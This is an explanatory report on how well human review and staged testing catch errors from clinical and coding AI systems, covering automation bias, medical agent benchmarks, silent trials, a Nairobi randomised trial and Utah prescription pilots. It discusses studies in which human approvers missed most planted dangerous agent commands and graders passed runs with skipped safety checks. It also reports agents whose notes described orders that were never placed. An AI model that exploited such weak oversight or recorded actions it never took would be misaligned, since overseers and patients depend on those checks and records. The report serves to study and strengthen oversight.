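The same caution applies to the larger literature on whether people and AI do better together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them from before language models were widely used. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and in tasks where the AI alone was better than the person.

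Later medical studies mostly found similar results. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

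These results weaken the case that requiring a physician's approval raises average quality, but they don't establish how often physicians would stop a dangerous order.

### Permission prompts

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't show how many dangerous commands they would approve. To test how careful people are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, Anthropic changed the text of a permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, but approving it didn't run anything harmful.

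The testers stopped 13.6% of the 1,053 commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they stopped. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone, so the human check would have added almost nothing.

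Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, and programmers may read more carefully when their own work is at risk. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

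### Why reviewers miss errors

**Most experiments contain far more mistakes than real work does.** In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to check photographs of filled pill bottles. The wrong pills were in 24% of the bottles, compared with about 1.5% in ordinary dispensing. The researchers also reduced their AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough of its mistakes in an hour. Pharmacists who expect one bad bottle in four have good reason to stay alert. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became worse at noticing failures as automation became more accurate. People checking a better system would then catch a smaller share of its errors, even if the system caused less harm in total. Of the experiments here, Anthropic's test comes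 closest to real conditions, with one bad command in a long session, and it has the lowest catch rate.

**Volume.** In the study of kidney alerts, prescribers who received more than 20 alerts over three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70%. The prescribers with more alerts may have had patients who tolerated the drugs, which could justify the overrides. A similar explanation fits Anthropic's figures less well, because the catch rate fell as prompts accumulated in the same kind of session.

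**Time pressure.** Lester and colleagues report that an average community pharmacy in the US dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and that pharmacists spend 30 to 48% of their time verifying them. One pharmacist doing all the checking in a 40-hour week would have 36 to 57 seconds per prescription. Thorough review takes much longer. In the AMIE study, checking a case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in earlier research, and the physicians still described it as hard work. A hospital that expects approval to take a few seconds is probably not expecting a thorough review.

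Interruptions may not matter much. Lyell and colleagues interrupted some of the students with a dose calculation and found no effect, perhaps because the half-finished order was still on the screen when the students returned.

A reader of a finished, well-organised note tends to start from its conclusion and look for flaws in the text. Omissions are harder to notice. In one AMIE case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Nothing in the note would have looked wrong, so the physician had to find the pain in the transcript. Many edits to AMIE's notes instead shortened the text or removed its reasoning.

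Requiring reviewers to open the underlying record doesn't fully solve this. Lyell and colleagues describe experiments in which people accepted wrong automated advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing". So even when a log shows that a doctor opened the laboratory results, the doctor may still have missed the error.

**Loss of skill.** Reviewers who stop doing a task may become worse at judging it. Medical Economics reports this pattern among endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they worked with AI assistance. If the same happens with prescribing, the catch rate a hospital measures in the first year will overstate how many errors its reviewers catch in the fifth year.

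Reviewers can also trust the software too little. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies find that people override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The overseers who weakened AMIE's diagnoses may have been doing this. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that review was careful either.

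### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. The policies therefore do harm, because they let an agency adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will check it, and that person takes the blame when the check fails. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then let the public review the decision.

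One reply is that review does more than catch errors. It can deter carelessness, since developers have a reason to fix bad outputs that come back with corrections. It also records what the system proposed and what the doctor changed, and gives the patient an identifiable person who is responsible. Vedadi and colleagues designed their system around this responsibility because the law in many countries requires a licensed professional to be accountable for a diagnosis or treatment.

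These benefits are real, but most of them also depend on the reviewer's attention. Reviewers who approve everything send no corrections to the developer, and their log records little except the time of each click. Responsibility is the exception, because the doctor is responsible for an order whether or not they read it, and Green objects to this arrangement. It seems fair to hold a doctor responsible for a wrong dose if the screen showed the patient's weight and the doctor had time to read it, but much less fair if the doctor had only forty seconds and half a medical record.

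Green's test seems right for medicine too. A hospital can keep an approval gate for its records and for legal reasons without measuring the gate's catch rate, but it shouldn't count the gate as protection against dangerous orders until it has measured that rate.

### Remedies

Lyell and colleagues report little success from teaching people about automation bias, exposing them to failures in advance or prompting them to verify the system's output. In the Pakistan trial, flawed advice misled physicians even though they had all had the training. Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

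Randomised trials support **showing reviewers how doubtful each output is**. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on assessments by three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

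The trial tested both additions together, so either could have produced the gain. If the traffic light produced most of it, the physicians may have simply relied on a second automated check that happened to be better than the first. Such a check is still useful, but it fails when all the models make the same mistake and the light stays green.

Lester and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which half the pharmacists saw a chart of the AI's uncertainty along with its advice. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, pharmacists with the chart rejected it 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for those without it. Each group had 15 pharmacists who each saw two such bottles, so the difference is only two decisions out of 30. The evidence on false alarms, where the AI wrongly rejected a bottle, is somewhat better because each pharmacist saw 16. Pharmacists with the chart correctly accepted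 86.2% of those bottles, compared with 81.2% for those without it. But the chart also made pharmacists doubt good advice, and across all bottles those with it were correct slightly less often (93.1%) than those without it (94.2%).

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether it helps people to decide before seeing software's advice. The idea is that a doctor who has already chosen a dose should be less likely to anchor on the software's. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments. In one, physicians were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because they rarely changed a diagnosis once they had committed to it.

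The dermatology physicians also answered before they saw the AI's answer, but when the AI was wrong, they still gave up a right answer about a third of the time. Deciding first also means the doctor has to do the work that the software was supposed to save, so it makes more sense for a few high-risk orders, such as a first dose of an anticoagulant, than for every renewal.

A less demanding version has the software alert the pharmacist only when its result differs from the pharmacist's decision. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 pharmacists but measured their trust in the AI, not their accuracy. Trust fell most when the software challenged a correct decision, so frequent false alerts might lead pharmacists to ignore it.

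**Planted errors.** Airport security staff see fake weapons inserted into X-ray images of luggage, and a hospital could put fake wrong orders into a review queue in the same way. There is little support for using planted errors to make reviewers more attentive, given the poor results from exposing people to failures in training. They are much more useful for measuring how many errors reviewers miss. For example, tired reviewers might reject only 10 of 10,000 orders, an agreement rate of 99.9%. If they catch 10% of planted errors, the hospital can estimate that about 100 of the orders were wrong and 90 of those reached patients.

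This estimate works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, because reviewers may catch every tenfold overdose but miss every order for a drug that a hospital stopped last week. The system also has to block planted orders after approval, as Anthropic's test did, so that no patient receives them.

**Sending only doubtful cases to a person** reduces the reviewers' load and makes errors more common among the cases they see. Both should help, but none of these trials tested the approach, and it fails when the software is confidently wrong, because nobody sees the case.

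**Limiting reviewers' load.** In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which suggests that shorter sessions would help, though none of these studies compared a capped workload with an ordinary one. Shorter sessions wouldn't be enough, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

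## Testing in stages, from past records to randomised rollout

Because reviewers miss so many errors, a hospital needs to know how often a system makes them before relying on reviewers to catch them. Testing usually goes through four stages. The system works first on past or simulated records, then silently on live cases, then with a few clinicians who check its work, and finally across many clinics with a comparison group. Each stage exposes patients to more risk than the last, so a team should start one only to answer questions it couldn't answer more safely.

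### Past records

In the first stage, the team gives the system a patient's record as it stood at some past moment and compares the output with what happened next. This test cannot harm patients, and it can cover thousands of cases.

Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-known example of why hospitals should test models on their own records. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 and found an AUC of 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

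The model also caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it would miss 67 and raise about 242 false alarms (33 correct alerts ÷ 0.12 = 275 alerts in all).

Other hospitals got quite different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is fairly good, across outside tests of the same model. Epic's second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, but still with many false alarms and large differences between institutions. A hospital therefore can't predict how well a model will perform there from the supplier's average.

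Testing on past records can also make a system look better than it is. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a live record system, warns against choosing test groups using information nobody had at the time. For example, a team might leave out patients who later moved to another hospital, but a live system would have to handle those patients when they arrived.

Software that writes orders is also hard to test on past records, because they show only the results of the orders doctors gave. If a doctor gave 5 mg of a drug and the software would have given 2.5 mg, an expert can judge which dose was more sensible, but the record doesn't show how the patient would have done on 2.5 mg.

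### Simulated record systems

Researchers test order-placing software in a copy of a hospital record system that holds real patients' records with the identities removed. The software, or *agent*, searches the records, places orders and writes notes, and a grading program checks the result. *MedAgentBench* (2025) was an early test of this kind, with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks written by clinicians. At first, the best model completed 69.67% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores of 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5.

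The test contains very little prescribing, so it is weak evidence that these models are nearly ready to prescribe. Ghafouri (2026) points out in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* that only three of the original tasks require a drug order. The simulated server confirms each order without saving it. The grading is also lenient about how an agent reaches its answer. Ghafouri took 38 correct runs in which the agent had checked a laboratory result before ordering, deleted the check and left the order in place. The grader passed all 38. An agent that orders potassium without checking the patient's potassium level may be right this time, but doing the same for a patient whose level is already high could be fatal.

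Ghafouri also tested whether language models could do the grading, using 416 runs with one deliberate error each. When the models were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't pick out errors that left the answer unchanged. When they were given the agent's actions and the record system's replies, they flagged runs containing such errors 81 percentage points more often than the correct originals. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, was the only one to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Combining the models with a program that checked the full record against fixed rules worked best, catching 97% of the errors.

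Developers can also train for a test. Chen and colleagues at Actava AI raised their own model's score from 84.7% to 97.3% in three rounds, mostly by studying its failures and generating similar practice tasks, though the third round corrected a fault in the test set-up. Some of this is real progress, because the untrained model often chose the right action and then sent it in a form the server would reject. But a score raised this directly is weaker evidence of how the model would do on other kinds of tasks.

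Longer tasks are much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The tasks take 27 steps on average, and the server stores the agent's orders so that a grader can inspect them. In the paper's sample task, a patient with failing adrenal glands writes to report fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent has to find the current hydrocortisone dose and recent results, decide whether the dose is too low, propose a new one, refer the patient to a cardiologist and write a plan in case the symptoms continue.

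GPT-5.5, which scored 89.4% on the short tasks, completed 46.3% of these. It and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, left out details such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning more often than they reached a plainly wrong conclusion, which was rare. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the right order in the note but never placed it, so on a real ward the next clinician would read that the patient was getting a drug that nobody had ordered.

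Newer models still fail most cases in tests where they have to question a simulated patient. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent interviews the patient, orders tests and records a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of 333 cases but met every requirement in only 29.4%. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 24.3%. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed about 21%. The best score on *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which also includes scans and data audits, is 57.3%.

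The gap between 90.7% and 29.4% means that diagnostic accuracy, the figure most often quoted for medical AI, is a poor guide to whether a system has done the work that makes its orders safe. These percentages are not rates of dangerous orders, because one forgotten question is enough to fail a whole case in KlinikeBench, and a good doctor on a busy day would fail some cases too.

A single run of each case isn't enough either. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each task with identical inputs. At a setting that allows random variation, one model placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, it ordered something on some runs and nothing on others. The benchmark's scores often didn't show this variation, because all five runs failed in 22 of the 43 tasks.

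Larger models are probably more consistent, but their results also vary between attempts. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the PhysicianBench tasks on all three attempts and about 57% on at least one, so it was inconsistent on more than a quarter of them.

Performance also depends on the software around the model. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) added programs that tracked each task, checked actions and enforced permissions. With up to three attempts per task, success improved in 19 of 24 combinations of model and test. A model's published score therefore doesn't carry over to a product that runs it with different software.

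This suggests that a system should need more than a high score to move to the next stage. The exact version the hospital plans to use should be tested several times on each of the hospital's own difficult cases, and a grader should check the steps as well as the final order. Someone should be able to explain every dangerous order and show that the fix works on cases the developer hasn't seen.

### Silent running

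In silent running, staff record the system's outputs on live cases, but nobody acts on them. Software that can place orders should therefore not have permission to send them at this stage.

Performance can fall sharply between the first two stages. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, no better than a coin toss. The team found that the live patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After the team corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live cases. No infant's treatment depended on the model during this time.

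A team that corrects a model until it does well on one set of patients may have fitted it to that set, so the team needs to test it on a second set.

DEPLOYR's developers also use silent running to check that the right data reach the model at the right time. An English hospital study of AI for chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used its silent period to choose the system's settings and prepare the formal safety case. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends that teams compare performance between groups of patients and test the system on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before clinicians see any output. For a drug-ordering system, a difficult input might be a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

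The strength of the evidence from a silent trial depends heavily on who runs it. A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them differently and have no formal guidance to follow, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. The review's preprint, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, adds that silent trials have had less attention than building models or running clinical trials. Melissa McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that she would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

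Timing needs particular care when testing ordering systems. If the doctor's order enters the record just before the software reads it, the software can copy the order and appear to agree with the doctor. The team should set a fixed decision time and hide anything entered after it from the software.

Experts need to review the cases where the software and the doctor disagreed, because the doctor's order isn't always right. Ideally they don't know which order came from the software. They should also review a sample of the cases where the two agreed, since both may have missed the same thing.

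Even a careful silent trial becomes less informative after the software's first decision. Suppose the software would have lowered a patient's insulin on Monday, but the doctor didn't. Tuesday's data then come from a patient who had the higher dose, so the software is never tested on the results of its own choice. A silent trial can test thousands of separate decisions well but provide little evidence about a week of treatment by the same system. It also can't show what clinicians will do with the output, because they haven't seen any.

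A team can reasonably move to the next stage once performance has held up on a second group of patients, experts have judged the serious disagreements, and the data have arrived reliably through ordinary nights and weekends. The number of cases needed depends on how rare the errors are.

### What changes when people start using it

Computerised order entry, which replaced handwritten drug orders, is the classic example of the danger of going live too quickly, although on average it has been a success. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled studies of adult patients and found about half as many preventable drug injuries as with paper orders (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71).

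Han and colleagues (2005) reported in *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* that the death rate at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh rose from 2.8% to 6.6% in the five months after it introduced computerised order entry. Del Beccaro and colleagues compared the 13 months before and after a children's hospital in Seattle introduced order entry, and found that the death rate fell from 4.2% to 3.46%, which could have been chance. The death rate also fell at Stanford's children's hospital.

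The Pittsburgh hospital switched over in about six days. The software wasn't recommending the wrong drugs, but the new process was slower in emergencies. Previously, staff could order drugs for a critically ill child who was still on the way from another hospital. Afterwards, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. At about the same time, the hospital also moved drugs from the wards to a central pharmacy, which added further delay.

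Seattle's doctors credited their better result to careful design and support, and Stanford, which switched about two years after the Pittsburgh findings came out, had time to learn from them. The studies also counted different patients. Han and colleagues looked only at children transferred from other hospitals, who were most at risk from a rule against early orders, while the Seattle study covered intensive care as a whole. None of the three studies had a comparison group, so a change in how sick the children were could explain part of any of these results. But delays in ordering drugs for children in shock could plausibly cause deaths, so better results at other hospitals are not a good reason to dismiss the Pittsburgh figures.

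Children's hospitals in general have had good but uneven results with electronic prescribing. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* covers 20 studies of its use for children. Of the 15 that measured medication errors, nine found a significant reduction. Three of the 20 suggested that the software could also increase harm.

Neither testing on past records nor running the software silently would have exposed the Pittsburgh problem, because staff keep working in the old way during both. Using the new software for one shift on one unit probably would have exposed it, the first time a nurse tried to prepare a drug for a child still in an ambulance.

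### Small supervised use

In the third stage, a few clinicians use the system with real patients under close observation. If the system takes external actions, this normally means pre-action review of everything it does. The team measures how often clinicians accept, change or reject the output, how long they take to decide, what goes wrong and whether the work around the system has changed.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting studies of this kind. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. It covers whether the system is safe and useful in practice, how people work with it and what a larger trial would need. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers must state, among other things, which patients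 and users the system is for, what current practice is and where the system fits into it.

For the apixaban order described earlier, a report along these lines would describe who reviews the order, what the reviewer sees on screen and what would happen without the software. Readers could then see that a good result from a clinic where pharmacists had ten minutes per order might not hold in a clinic where they have one minute.

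Two related guidelines apply to larger trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's plan and CONSORT-AI covers the report of its results, as *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains. All three guidelines improve what researchers write down, but a study can follow DECIDE-AI fully and still describe an unsafe system.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has published an account of this stage (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to look for mistakes in the clinician's notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment, but the clinician makes every decision.

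In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it rated, but with a sample that small, the tool could still give harmful advice in as many as 3% of visits. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background and show a traffic light. Green means no concern, yellow is advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of warnings right. The tool first checked the case as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In the final version, the check runs when the clinician finishes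 a section of the record.

A wider rollout began in January 2025 and exposed more faults. When many clinicians were working at once, the advice arrived too late to be useful, a problem nobody had seen in earlier tests. Engineers had to bring the average delay below three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had collected the drugs, so even an instant warning was too late. A hospital that puts an approval gate in front of prescriptions will probably find similar habits, and it is much better to find them while only a few clinics use the system.

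Small studies can't show whether patients do better. They include too few people, the clinicians are often volunteers who like the technology, and there is usually no comparison group. They can justify a larger trial if the software has stopped changing from week to week, reviewers can keep up, and the people responsible for safety have investigated every serious error. In a hospital, a committee usually decides whether to run the larger trial.

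### A randomised comparison in Nairobi

Penda randomised that wider rollout, giving AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from the end of January to mid-April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. The software ran silently for the other clinicians, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, or that the study was about AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

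| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction after the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (could be chance) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (could be chance) | 12.7% |

The reductions are relative. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, which implies that the raters found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. That is a useful improvement, but treatment errors remained common.

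At first, the red warnings made little difference. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, although one group couldn't see the warnings. Korom and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians with the tool were only sometimes seeing the warnings or acting on them.

Penda responded by making the software more reliable and starting what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others, managers discussed real cases in which a warning had helped, and each clinician with the tool saw how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that trigger a red warning, and the share of their visits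 that started with one fell from 45% to 35%.

This is good evidence that a hospital can't switch a tool on and measure its effect the next day. It also makes the main result harder to interpret, because only the clinicians with the tool got the coaching and the rankings, and some of the gain may have come from the extra attention. A third group with coaching but no tool would have helped to separate the tool's effect from the coaching's. This matters less for a hospital deciding whether to copy the whole programme, including the coaching.

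The raters also judged care from written records, which the tool prompted clinicians to complete. A fuller note can make the same care look better, which may explain why the largest improvement was in history-taking. Two raters who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

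Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients had answered. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

Penda's study covered 15 clinics, which makes it stronger than much of the field in at least one respect. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review by Lam and colleagues of 39 randomised trials of AI tools in medicine. Of those trials, 59% took place at a single centre, only 20.5% had a low risk of bias, and about 77% had positive results.

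### Stepped-wedge rollout

Randomising individual clinicians works for a tool that advises one person at a time. If the software changes how a whole clinic handles orders, the team can randomise whole clinics instead, because randomising individuals would make the pharmacists and nurses run two systems side by side.

A *stepped-wedge trial* does this while gradually giving the system to everyone. All the clinics start without it. At regular intervals, another randomly chosen group switches over, until all have it. The design is still uncommon for medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* found it in two of 31 randomised trials.

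Here is an invented example, with errors per 100 orders. Bold figures are from clinics that have the software.

| Clinics | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | **7** | **6** | **5** | **4** |
| Group B | 10 | 9 | **6** | **5** | **4** |
| Group C | 10 | 9 | 8 | **5** | **4** |
| Group D | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | **4** |

Errors were already falling by one a month everywhere, perhaps because of better training, and the software removes another two. The bold figures average 5 and the others average 9, so a simple comparison gives a reduction of four errors per 100 orders, twice the software's true effect. The estimate is too high because most of the months with the software come late, when errors were lower anyway.

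Comparing clinics within the same month avoids it. In month 3, clinics with the software have 6 errors and clinics without it have 8, which gives the correct difference of two. Statisticians do this for all the months at once with a model such as:

errors = clinic's usual level + effect of the month + (θ × X)

X is 0 before a clinic gets the software and 1 afterwards, and θ is the effect of the software, here −2. Real analyses also have to allow for similarity between orders from the same clinic, which means researchers learn less from 1,000 orders from one clinic than from 100 orders from each of ten.

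This simple version assumes that the software has its full effect from the first day, which it plainly didn't in Nairobi. If each clinic needs a month to learn the system, the model will mix the poor first month with the better ones that follow and probably underestimate the software's eventual effect. Researchers can plan to leave a settling-in period out of the main analysis, but they should still watch that period for harm, because deaths in Pittsburgh rose in the five months after the switch.

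The pause between steps is the design's most useful safety feature. If group A has more serious errors in month 2 than the other groups, the team can stop before group B switches. The team needs to decide in advance what would make it stop, because once the rollout is under way there will be a schedule, a budget and a lot of people who want to carry on. The steps also have to be long enough for harm to appear. A month is long enough for wrong doses that a pharmacist notices the same day, but too short for kidney damage that takes half a year to develop.

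A drawback of this design is that every clinic ends up with the software, most of them before anyone knows the final result. That is acceptable when the system already has good evidence behind it and the hospital couldn't install it everywhere at once anyway. When there is real doubt about the system's safety, it's better to leave some clinics without it until the results are in.

A trial also tests only the level of supervision it used. A hospital that wants to review actions afterwards instead of beforehand needs to randomise that change, using the same software in every clinic and removing the approval step in only some of them.

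## Utah's prescription pilots, stage by stage

Utah is letting companies test a move from doctors approving each prescription to doctors reviewing it afterwards. The tests have no randomised comparison to measure the effect of the change. Under what is called a *regulatory sandbox*, the state can suspend specific rules for one company for a limited time while it collects data. Doctronic, which offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, was the first company to use the sandbox for prescriptions.

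Doctronic's software may renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement waives only state rules, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

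### From request to renewal

A patient first creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company, partly so that nobody can collect extra refills under several names. The patient then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name on the label is the patient's. If either step fails, the process stops. Otherwise, the software checks Surescripts, the dispensing network, for a newer prescription. If the network lists a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

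The software then interviews the patient in eight parts:

1. the exact drug, dose and frequency
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. new side effects
5. other medicines and supplements that could interact with it
6. recent illnesses and laboratory tests
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

Finally, the software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, which varies by drug, the patient must see a clinician in person or online.

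The photograph and the dispensing record don't depend on the patient's memory, so they should catch a wrong drug or dose fairly well. The interview is weaker protection because it catches only what patients notice and report.

### Phases and pass marks

All the prescribing pilots start with pre-action review, then move to retrospective review and finally to sampled review. The table compares Doctronic's original terms with those of two later pilots. Legion Health's software renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health's writes new prescriptions for acne. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Utah signed the Legion Health agreement in mid-March 2026.

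| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two doctors |
| Agreement rate needed to move on | None set | Above 98% | At least 95% over hundreds of cases, with no missed exclusions |
| Review after sending | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Every week |
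| Agreement rate needed to move on | None set | Above 99% | None in the state's FAQ |
| Sampled review | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal in that phase.

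Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks but sets no number that the company has to reach. In phase one, the benchmarks are the share of requests the software approves, how often it agrees with doctors, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy's system. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients, although Doctronic must separately report any complaint or bad outcome it learns of.

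According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate, and missing a benchmark stops its promotion. Doctronic has no published rate, so its promotion depends on the office's judgement. Officials can weigh how serious the disagreements were, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a promotion was justified.

Legion's limits are stricter, allowing no more than four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. A fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also describes a narrower scope, which excludes benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and antipsychotics. The software must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

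### Results from phase one

Doctronic had little direct evidence about renewals when it applied. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan agreed in 99.2%. Doctronic's co-founders Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz co-wrote the study. Treating a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug.

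The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them only as percentages. Here they are converted to a notional 1,000 requests:

| Result | Percentage | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
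| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor accepted the renewal | 6% of recommendations | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal | 3% of recommendations | 22 |
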